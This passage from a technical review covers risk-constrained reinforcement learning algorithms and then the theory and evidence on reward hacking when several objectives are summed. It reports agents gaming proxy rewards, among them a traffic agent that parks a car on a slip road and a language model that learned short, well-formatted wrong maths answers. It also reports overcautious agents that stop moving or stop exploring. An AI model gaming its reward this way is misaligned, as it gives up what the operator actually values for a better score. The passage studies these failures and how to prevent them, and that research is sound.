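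Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. It stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, and it adds a small bonus for random behaviour so that the policy keeps exploring. In 2021, Yang and colleagues adapted it into worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). Apart from the bonus, the policy network in WCSAC learns to choose actions that maximise

$$Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}\big[Z_C(s,a)\big],$$

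where *Q<sub>R</sub>* is the predicted future reward and *Z<sub>C</sub>* the predicted distribution of future cost. The first version assumed that *Z<sub>C</sub>* was Gaussian, and a version from 2023 learned its quantiles instead. The multiplier λ rises when the predicted CVaR is above the budget and falls when it is below.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, object that this multiplier depends on the critic being accurate. Suppose the critic correctly estimates that policy B's accidents cost 400 but puts their probability at 0.3% instead of 5%. The predicted average of the worst 5% is then 24, which is within a budget of 25, so λ falls even though the true CVaR is 400. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, updates λ using the CVaR of the total costs in a window of recent episodes. The policy still uses the critic to compare actions, so an underestimate weakens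 the penalty. But if the critic still predicts higher costs for the dangerous actions, λ keeps rising until the penalty takes effect.

They also prove that if the root mean square error of the predicted quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε. With ε = 0.05, a quantile error of 1 can shift CVaR by up to 4.5. The developer doesn't know δ during training, so they can't use the theorem to set a safety margin. Another of their theorems bounds the probability of exceeding the budget, but the printed bound contains 1 − ε where their definition of CVaR requires ε. With ε = 0.05 and an exponential tail, the printed bound is 35% and the corrected bound would be 1.8%. The printed bound adds nothing, because any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint already exceeds the budget in at most 5% of episodes.

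On ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds (independent training runs), SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, including one tie with WCSAC. It had the highest return among the algorithms within the budget on only four tasks, all velocity tasks. On all four navigation tasks, an algorithm that constrained only the mean cost had a higher return while staying within the budget. The widest gap was on PointCircle1, where the mean-constrained algorithm had a return of 69.6 and a mean cost of 4.0, while SL-SAC had a return of 46.7 and a mean cost of 19.2. The main results give only mean costs, so they don't show whether the tails of SL-SAC's cost distributions were thinner.

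Keswani and colleagues also varied ε, the fraction of worst outcomes that the constraint covers. Smaller values reduced the average cost during training with little loss of return, while ε = 1, which constrains the mean, often left the cost near or above the budget. The smallest value they tried was 0.2, so the result is only weak evidence about constraints on the worst 5% or 2%. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, they set a budget of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. Every algorithm exceeded it, although SL-SAC came closer than the others.

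### Utility-Constrained Policies

WCSAC and SL-SAC constrain the cost still to come and take no account of what the episode has already cost. Utility-Constrained Policies (UCP), the algorithm of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, adds the running total to the state and limits the mean excess over the budget. It is also built on SAC, and its training loop has five steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw a budget at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 30, and set the running total to minus that budget.
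2. Run the policy, add each cost to the running total, and store every step.
3. Train two distributional critics for reward and one for cost, each with 100 quantiles. Of the two reward critics, use the one with the lower mean prediction, because critics tend to overestimate.
4. Train the policy to maximise the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted excess.
5. When an episode ends, raise the multiplier for its budget if the actual excess was above a small tolerance, and otherwise lower it.

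There are 31 multipliers, one for each budget. To see how the fourth step works, suppose the robot has 5 units of budget left, so its running total is −5. For one action, the critic predicts four equally likely future costs of 0, 2, 8 and 20. Adding the running total gives −5, −3, 3 and 15. Negative numbers count as zero, so the mean excess is (0 + 0 + 3 + 15)/4 = 4.5, and with λ = 0.1 the action loses 0.45 points. An action with predicted costs of 0, 1, 2 and 5 loses nothing.

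The running total is undiscounted, unlike the stock in the theory by Ávila Pires and colleagues. Dividing the stock by γ at every step inflates early costs. With γ = 0.99, a cost grows about 150-fold over 500 steps, and the policy has to learn to act across this huge range. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that the discounted version performed much worse, but they have no theory for the undiscounted one. The undiscounted version also adds an undiscounted total of past costs to the critic's discounted prediction of future costs. With the navigation tasks' γ of 0.999, a cost about 700 steps ahead counts for only half its value in that prediction.

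Even a very small tolerance in the fifth step can raise the return considerably. An excess can't be negative, so with a tolerance of zero the multiplier could never fall, and if it rose too high early on, it would stay too high. On CarGoal1 with a budget of 0, the return was 13.3 with no tolerance, 26.2 with a tolerance of one millionth and 28.4 with one ten-thousandth, while the mean cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.8. The number of multipliers also affects the return. With a budget of 5, the return was 0.1 with four multipliers and 30.1 with 31.

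Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared UCP with seven algorithms, using five seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. UCP had the highest return on all 16 navigation tasks. On CarGoal1 its return was 33.3, compared with 18.7 for the best competitor that stayed within the budget, which ended each training episode once it exceeded the budget. UCP matched or beat the others on the velocity tasks, but there Moghimi and Ávila Pires picked the best of four budgets for UCP after training, while the competitors had only one.

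Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on tasks with the same name. On PointCircle1, SAC with a multiplier on the mean cost had a return of 71.6 in tests by Keswani and colleagues but 42.5 in tests by Moghimi and Ávila Pires. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also warn that some earlier papers changed the simulator's time step or switched off its random layouts.

### The same agent with and without a tail constraint

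To isolate the effect of the constraint, Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained versions of UCP that limit the mean cost. The table shows their results on CarGoal1 with a budget of 25.

| What the constraint limits | Running total in the state | Budgets in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean excess (UCP) | yes | random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
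| Mean excess | yes | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean cost | yes | random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Mean cost | yes | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Mean cost | no | 25 only | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the constraint. Limiting the excess instead of the mean cut the share of episodes over budget from 32.6% to 0.7% and reduced the return by 18%. UCP gave up less return but exceeded the budget in 9.4% of episodes by an average of 6.4, so its mean excess was about 0.6. That is far below the 9.3 in the fourth row but far above the tolerance of one millionth. UCP's constraint therefore strongly influences the policy, but the finished policy doesn't satisfy it.

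Stricter constraints sacrificed more reward on harder tasks. With the running total and a single budget, the version that limits the mean cost kept it within 25 on nine of the 16 navigation tasks. On six of these it earned between 8% and 83% more than UCP, and on the other three, all Circle tasks, UCP earned slightly more. This counts against the suggestion that stricter constraints improve results even when only the mean cost matters. However, UCP often used only about half of the permitted mean cost, so it might have earned more with a looser budget.

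Results on the velocity tasks give the suggestion some support. On Hopper, a one-legged runner, the single-budget agent with a running total earned 1,487 when it limited the excess and 617 when it limited the mean. On Swimmer the figures were 168 and 21, but an agent that limited the mean without a running total also reached 168. So the failure on Swimmer came from combining the mean constraint with the running total.

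Much of UCP's lead over the seven competitors does not come from tail constraints. The agent in the last row of the table limits the mean cost and does not track past costs, yet its return is almost twice that of the best competitor that stays within the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires included this agent to show how much a distributional critic and other standard components contribute, such as a training target that uses ten steps of actual rewards and costs before relying on a prediction.

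A limit on mean excess also does not restrict how often episodes exceed the budget. On the Ant task, UCP exceeded it in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 25.7% for the memoryless agent. But the episodes that exceeded the budget had an average cost of 27.6 under UCP and 42.3 under the memoryless agent. In videos of the velocity tasks, the agents ran too fast at first, used up the budget and then slowed down.

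Giving each kind of cost its own budget also helped. In CarGoal2, a version of UCP with a separate critic and multiplier for each of the three kinds of cost achieved a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, with a budget of 15 for each kind. Ordinary UCP achieved a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. When the three budgets were 25 each, the return rose to 16.4, but the total cost rose to 27.9, because three separate budgets of 25 don't limit the sum to 25.

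### Quantiles and spectral measures

Other researchers kept the distributional critic but changed the risk measure. Jung and colleagues (2022) constrained a quantile of the cost distribution. Kim and colleagues (2024) constrained spectral risk measures, which complicate the policy update because they are nonlinear in the cost distribution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, credit Kim and colleagues with a linear form that is much easier to compute than WCSAC's approximation.

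### Limiting the size of each update

A multiplier increases only after the policy violates the constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to prevent violations. It collects episodes with the current policy and estimates how small parameter changes would affect mean reward and mean cost. These estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so CPO considers only new policies within a small KL divergence of it, a set called the trust region. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO takes a step to lower the cost.

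CPO constrains the mean. A later trust-region algorithm called SDAC constrains a combination of the mean and the standard deviation, which McCarthy and colleagues note is not a coherent risk measure. Tangri and Calliess's Canary, the algorithm in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, applies CPO's update to the Cantelli constraint. Writing μ for the mean total cost and *d* for the budget, it rearranges the constraint as

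$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\mathbb{E}[C^2]+2d\mu-\frac{\mu^2}{\varepsilon}-d^2\le 0.$$

This form is useful because it contains only two averages, the mean cost and the mean squared cost. CPO's method can predict how a small policy change affects an average if that average is a sum over time steps. The mean squared cost becomes such a sum once the state includes the running total of cost, so Canary trains one critic for reward, one for cost and one for this augmented cost.

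The constraint may be out of reach within a single update, especially early in training. Canary then chooses among three kinds of step:

- If some policy in the trust region meets both the Cantelli constraint and the budget for the mean, it takes the one with the highest predicted reward.
- If the region contains policies that meet the budget for the mean but none that also meet the Cantelli constraint, it stays within the mean budget and reduces the Cantelli violation as far as possible.
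- If no policy in the region meets even the budget for the mean, it reduces the mean cost and ignores the rest.

The mean has priority because the Cantelli constraint compares the variance with (*d* − μ)², which is also large when the mean is far above the budget. A robot whose cost was always 1,000 would have zero variance and so would satisfy the inequality with a budget of 25.

### Canary's results

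Tangri and Calliess trained each algorithm 30 times on three tasks, allowing at most a 2% chance of exceeding the budget. The tasks were the frozen lake, EcoAnt (the four-legged robot with a limited battery), and PointGoal (a rewritten version of a Safety Gymnasium task, with a budget of 100). In the next table, a run counts as safe if at most 2% of episodes in the second half of training exceeded the budget.

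| Algorithm | EcoAnt: over budget | EcoAnt: safe runs | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: over budget | PointGoal: safe runs | PointGoal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| CPO, limit on violation rate | 3.0% | 0% | 203 | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PPO with a CVaR multiplier | 4.8% | 3% | 48 | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8% | 0% | 123 | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
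| Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on both tasks and was the only algorithm that was reliably safe on EcoAnt. On PointGoal, CPO with a CVaR limit was safe equally often and had a higher average reward, though the runs varied too much to establish a difference in reward. Canary earned 94% less reward than unconstrained PPO on both tasks. Since PPO exceeded the budget in more than half of its episodes, much of its reward was presumably unattainable for any safe policy, but the experiments don't show how much.

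Canary stayed within the 2% limit on EcoAnt and PointGoal even though every run on these tasks ended up violating its Cantelli constraint. At that limit, the constraint requires the budget to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost, but the typical distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. The policies were still safe because the Cantelli inequality allows for worse cost distributions than the ones that occurred, which makes the constraint much stricter than the limit itself. On the frozen lake, 22 of the 30 runs met the constraint.

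A developer could perhaps get some of the reward back by setting a looser limit. In a separate test on the frozen lake with 500 seeds, the actual violation rates were between a quarter and half of the limits. But that ratio depends on the shape of the cost distribution, so a correction that is right for one task may be unsafe for another.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

CPO and Canary come with a bound on how far a single update can exceed the budget. For the mean cost, the excess is at most

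$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma_c}{(1-\gamma_c)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where δ is now the radius of the trust region, γ<sub>c</sub> the discount factor for costs, and α the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. With Canary's radius of 0.01, γ<sub>c</sub> = 0.99 and α = 1, the bound is 1,400. A developer with a budget of 25 learns nothing from it. The experiments used undiscounted costs, so γ<sub>c</sub> was 1 and the bound was infinite.

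The bound also assumes that the algorithm knows the mean costs and advantages exactly, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge. In practice the algorithm estimates them from a batch of episodes, and when accidents are rare, the error can be as large as the quantity being estimated. The theorem helps explain why small steps are sensible, but the evidence that Canary is safe comes from the experiments.

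WCSAC's original Gaussian assumption is a different kind of weakness. On PointGoal, as on EcoAnt, a Gaussian with the measured mean and variance greatly understates the chance of exceeding the budget, on PointGoal by a factor of about 30,000. That factor exaggerates the danger for an algorithm like WCSAC, because the budget there is five standard deviations above the mean, where Gaussian probabilities are tiny. A Gaussian CVaR constraint with ε = 0.02 only requires the budget to be 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, the true chance of exceeding such a budget is at most 14.6%. The danger is still serious, because if the mean and variance are right, a policy can satisfy the Gaussian constraint while exceeding the budget about seven times as often as permitted.

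### Oscillating multipliers

A multiplier that responds only to accumulated violations tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues (2020) therefore adjusted the multiplier with a PID controller, a tool from engineering that also responds to the current violation and its trend. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results suggest that PID control doesn't reliably keep an agent within its budget. SAC with an ordinary multiplier had a mean cost above 25 on 11 of the 16 navigation tasks, and SAC with a PID multiplier did on 10.

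Tangri and Calliess had similar trouble with PPO combined with a CVaR multiplier, the only algorithm whose settings they tuned by search. On EcoAnt, a stronger response to violations reduced the violation rate to about twice the limit. Strengthening the response further made the multiplier unstable, and the reward collapsed. On the frozen lake, all 12 settings left between 32% and 37% of episodes over budget, even with the multiplier at its maximum. Instability can't explain this failure. They conclude that the CVaR penalty gave the policy no usable direction for improvement.

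On EcoAnt, Canary's violation rate was steadier than that of PPO with a CVaR multiplier. In the second half of training, Canary's rate varied by 0.14 percentage points and PPO's by 2.1, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. On the frozen lake, Canary and CPO with a CVaR limit were about equally steady.

### Caution that stops exploration

An agent that avoids every action with an uncertain cost may never learn which actions are safe. McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze with two paths to a goal. The short path brings more reward and usually costs less, but a guard occasionally appears there and raises the cost far above the budget. The long path has a fixed cost within the budget, so a cautious agent should take it. WCSAC took neither path when the guard was rare enough. McCarthy and colleagues think that the critic overestimated the cost of the long path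 and that the agent never gathered the data to correct this because it avoided that path.

Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), uses a separate policy for exploration. ORAC trains two critics for reward and several for cost. Where the critics' estimates differ, it shifts the exploration policy towards actions that might have a high reward or a low tail cost. Suppose the cost critics' estimates of the long path's tail cost average 30, with a standard deviation of 10. An optimistic estimate one standard deviation below the average is 20, which is within a budget of 25, so the agent tries the path and learns its real cost. The weight on cost rises when the optimistic estimate is above the budget and falls when it is below. McCarthy and colleagues report that ORAC found the long path and improved the balance of reward and cost on two Safety Gymnasium tasks and in a simulation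 of building energy management.

UCP's random budgets seem to address the same problem. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 0, an agent trained only on that budget had a return of 1.6 and a mean cost of 0.7, while UCP had a return of 20.6 and a mean cost of 1.9. UCP probably learned to reach the goals in training episodes with looser budgets and could then apply this under the strict budget.

Both remedies work by allowing more risk during training. With ORAC, some paths that look promising will turn out to be dangerous.

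### Accidents during training

None of these algorithms prevents accidents while the policy is learning. Canary's results leave out the first half of training, and in the frozen lake tests with different limits, the violation rate stayed near 35% for a while before it fell. Moghimi and Ávila Pires measure the costs of finished policies. The trust region method is meant to limit violations at every update, but it includes recovery steps because the policy often starts outside the budget and can't return in one step.

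All the results in this section come from simulators. UCP's navigation agents trained for 3 million steps. A real robot making ten decisions a second would need 83 hours of driving for one such run, and the early hours would be the most dangerous. Training in a simulator and then moving the policy to the robot avoids this, but the constraint then applies to the simulator's cost distribution. A violation rate of 0.2% depends on a few unusual episodes, and a small error in how the simulator models a slippery kerb or a weak battery could make it several times higher or lower.

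## What counts as reward hacking when there are several objectives

The algorithms described so far keep cost separate from reward. Many designers instead add all their objectives into one score, and the agent can then raise the score by giving up one objective for another. Some of these trade-offs are what the designer asked for, and others are reward hacking.

Suppose the parcel robot's operator values a point of punctuality, *x*, as much as a point of saved energy, *y*, so the true value of a policy is *x* + *y*. The programmer gives energy too much weight, so the robot trains on the proxy reward *x* + 3*y*.

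| Policy | *x* | *y* | True value, *x* + *y* | Proxy, *x* + 3*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Slow | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

If training moves the robot from brisk to slow driving, the proxy rises from 7 to 10 and the true value falls from 5 to 4, which is reward hacking. But if the operator actually values energy three times as much as punctuality, the true value also rises from 7 to 10, and the same change is a legitimate trade-off. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so a definition of reward hacking has to mention the true objective as well as the behaviour.

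### The formal definition

Skalse and colleagues define hackability for a pair of reward functions. Write *J* for the mean return of a policy. The pair is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Here π is brisk driving and π′ is slow driving. The answer depends on the environment and on which policies are available.

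Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if a harmful change in policy exists, whether or not training ever finds it. They chose this standard because nobody can predict the path that training takes, but they concede that it is strict. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot will never find that policy. A recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), instead uses "reward hacking" to mean that optimisation during training systematically favours outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective.

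Whether a result counts as worse also depends on what it is compared with. If the robot starts out motionless, with *x* and *y* both zero, and ends up driving slowly, training has raised the true value from 0 to 4. Slow driving is therefore better than what the untrained robot did, but still worse than brisk driving.

### Why a slightly wrong weight is enough

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, one that includes a policy whose action probabilities one can adjust slightly in every direction without leaving the set). On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but it holds for any transition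 probabilities.

The condition holds for the set of all random policies, the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that take one particular action in each state at least 99% of the time. Restricting attention to well-trained or nearly deterministic agents therefore doesn't help.

This is because mean return is linear in the shares of time that make up a policy's occupation (or occupancy) measure. Going from brisk to slow driving changes *x* by −3 and *y* by +2, which lowers the true value by 1 and raises the proxy by 3. Even with a proxy of *x* + 1.01*y*, changing *x* by −1.005 and *y* by +1 lowers the true value by 0.005 and raises the proxy by the same amount. If the robot can adjust its behaviour freely in both directions, only weights exactly proportional to the true ones rule out every such change.

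The theorem shows that a slightly wrong weight always makes the proxy hackable, but not how much the operator can lose. Suppose the true objective is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* + (1 + δ)*y*, and training finds the policy that maximises the proxy. The loss of true value is then at most δ times the difference in *y* between this policy and the truly best one. If δ is 0.01 and *y* can vary by no more than 10, the operator loses at most 0.1.

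The loss can be large when the proxy overstates a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a common state, a stepping stone and a final goal, whose true rewards are 0, −1 and a large number *M*. An agent that heads for the goal must then spend a very long time in the common state. If the proxy also gives *M*/20, only a twentieth of the largest reward, at the stepping stone, the best policy for the proxy is to stay there and collect it at every step, even though the true reward for each step is −1.

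A proxy reward can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because switching from the kitchen alone to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the value to the owner from 3 to 2.5.

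Even with the original values, the problem returns if the robot can act randomly. Suppose a robot always cleans the attic and has a one-in-five chance of cleaning the bedroom each day. It earns an average reward of 1.2 for work worth an average of 1.3. That is more reward than a robot gets for cleaning only the kitchen, which earns 1 for work worth 2.

### Wrong weights

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how much harm an imperfect proxy reward does. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the results with a true reward they also wrote. Four of the nine proxies had what they call misweighting, which means that a proxy includes the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance.

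Only one of those four misweighted proxies, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly, led to a lower true reward as the networks grew. The other three, which had too small a penalty on acceleration, too little weight on health in the pandemic and too little weight on smooth movement in the Atari game, did not. In a separate test of the Atari proxy, however, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Of the five proxies that omitted or mismeasured something, four led to a lower true reward as the networks grew. These results fit the bound above, since a wrong weight does limited damage when the overweighted quantity can't change much. But four examples with weights chosen by the experimenters can't establish how dangerous misweighting is in general.

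Pan and colleagues also checked whether the harmful proxies were unrelated to the true reward. In most cases the two correlated positively across the episodes of a trained policy, and the correlation was negative in only one of the four environments. A designer who tests a proxy by its correlation with the true objective could therefore approve one that later does harm.

### An objective left out

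Leaving out an objective is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case with a model in which a person values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the machine's proxy counts only some of those attributes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because well-being is hard to measure. Here is one path the system might take.

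| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because revenue and engagement are low and can be raised with little loss of diversity and well-being. After the midpoint, each further gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost. The proxy rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

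Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For any level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the true value to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

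They also give simpler sufficient conditions. The benefit of an attribute per unit of resources must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows, benefits and resource use must each add up across attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute must use at least a fixed minimum of resources.

The disaster in the theorem requires an attribute that can keep falling and keep releasing resources as it does. In the recommendation example, diversity releases nothing more once it reaches zero, so the total loss from the peak is about 6 points. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises a fixed proxy to the end. If the machine holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. People can also prevent the disaster by repeatedly replacing the proxy with whichever attributes currently matter most, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the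 world slowly enough for them to react.

### A component that the agent can inflate

A proxy can include every objective with the correct weight and still fail because it measures one of them badly. Suppose the parcel robot's energy score, *y*, counts minutes with the motor off. If the robot parks behind a hedge, the measured *y* rises from 1 to 6, but the energy it saves per parcel stays at 1, and late parcels lower *x* from 4 to 1. With equal weights, the proxy rises from 5 to 7 while the true value falls from 5 to 2.

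A weight below 0.6 on energy would prevent this exchange. But if the robot can inflate the score without limit, any positive weight will eventually fail to prevent it. The boat in CoastRunners could inflate one component of its score without limit because the targets kept reappearing.

Inflation can be less obvious when the proxy is a reasonable measurement. In one traffic task from Pan and colleagues, the true objective included short average commutes, and the proxy used high average speed instead. Small networks let a car merge from the slip road, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could drive faster, but the average commute got longer because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

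### Sound components and a poor mixture

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that adding rewards together can cause reward hacking even when each reward is valid. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted but wrong answers, which earn 2 points.

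A short, well-formatted, correct answer scores 3, so a better policy would also score higher on the proxy. This could still be hacking under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, since two rewards can have the same best policy but rank others differently. Whether it is hacking depends on the true objective. If that is the plain sum of the three components, the change from step 35 to step 40 was an improvement, and the only failure is that learning stopped before reaching a better policy. In that case, the sum itself doesn't cause learning to get stuck. An agent can mix policies, so shifting gradually from any inferior policy towards the best one raises the mean reward all the way. Learning gets stuck because of how a network learns from a limited sample of its own answers.

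But Yuan and colleagues don't appear to regard the plain sum as the true objective. On one of their two models, equal weighting averaged 75 out of 100 over the three criteria on test problems, compared with 67 for their own method. They still consider their method better, and it did raise accuracy from 38% to 61%. During the collapse in training, format and length together gained 0.696 while accuracy lost 0.168, which is a net loss only if accuracy matters more than 4.1 times as much as each of the other two. Most users of a mathematics model surely value accuracy that highly, but in that case the equal weights were wrong from the start.

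"Aggregation-induced reward hacking" therefore covers two failures: learning can stop short of a better mixture, or the weights can be wrong. Only the second should be called reward hacking. More thorough optimisation helps with the first but makes the second worse.

### Reward functions for automated driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that trained driving agents and examines ten of the reward functions in detail. Nine of the ten allow a comparison between a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of those nine give the crash the higher score.

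To see how this happens, suppose a reward function pays 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip and subtracts 40 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway has a total of 50 − 40 = 10, while the parked car has 0. A penalty of 150 puts the two in the right order, but the weights still imply an acceptable crash rate. Knox and colleagues calculate it by finding the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and staying parked score the same:

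$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

In the example, 0 = 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.5. The car then crashes halfway through one trip for every trip it completes, or once every 15 km. This distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants driving to score above parking only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres needs a penalty of 10 million points.

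All nine reward functions scored driving above parking even for a car with 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. These weights are clearly wrong, though one of the nine functions was written for a racing game. The calculation also leaves out the discounting that nearly all the publications used in training, so the trained cars may not have driven as recklessly as the rewards allowed.

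A driving reward that counts progress but omits passenger comfort permits violent acceleration and braking. Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. An agent can earn these rewards while driving worse overall. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

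Knox and colleagues distinguish rewards for habits from rewards for outcomes that people want. If fuel and safety both have the right weights, designers should accept a car that saves fuel but is slightly less safe. Optimisation may then lower one objective without lowering the total value. Getting the weights right is harder when objectives overlap. Penalties for collisions and repair costs both count a dented bumper, so together they give damage to the car more weight than the designer may realise.

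Driving agents can also settle on a poor policy even when the weights are correct. Under a realistic collision penalty, a beginner that still crashes frequently scores best by never moving, although a safe driver would score higher. It then stops learning, like the overcautious agent in McCarthy and colleagues' maze. Few people would call staying parked reward hacking, which is another reason not to use the term when the reward is sound but the agent learns poorly.

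Lowering the collision penalty until the car starts to drive makes the reward's weights wrong. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the agent learned acceptable behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

### Why the true value can rise and then fall

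Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy often improves performance on the true objective at first and then worsens it.

The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners are occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, a small step from the interior in the proxy reward's direction also raises the true reward. When training reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy reward but may lower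 the true reward.

The parcel robot shows this in two dimensions, if *x* and *y* stand in for the occupancy measure. Suppose *x* ≤ 4, *y* ≤ 3 and 2*x* + 3*y* ≤ 11. Brisk and slow driving are two corners of this region, joined by an edge. Training starts in the interior and always moves in the direction that raises *x* + 3*y* fastest.

| Stage of training | *x* | *y* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
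| Start | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Reaches the edge | 2.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| End, slow driving | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The robot's punctuality and energy scores both rise as it approaches the edge. As it then moves along the edge, it loses three points of punctuality for every two points of energy it gains, and the true value falls.

On the first stretch the proxy gains 3.16 points per unit of distance, and along the edge only 0.83. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop. The designer supplies an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops before the first step for which

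$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert \tilde R\rVert,$$

where η is a policy's occupancy measure and *R̃* is the proxy's reward vector, projected onto the space in which the polytope lies. The rule stops training as soon as some reward function within the angle θ of the proxy would begin to fall. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the policy at that point has the best guaranteed true reward of any on the path.

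In the example, the angle between the two rewards is 26.6 degrees, so the threshold is 0.447 × 3.16 = 1.41. Training stops at the edge with a true value of 4.5, which is better than 4 but below the 5 from brisk driving. If the designer had assumed an angle of at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.55 and training would have continued to slow driving. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have given up 1.5 points unnecessarily.

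The experiments used small artificial environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. For each one, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

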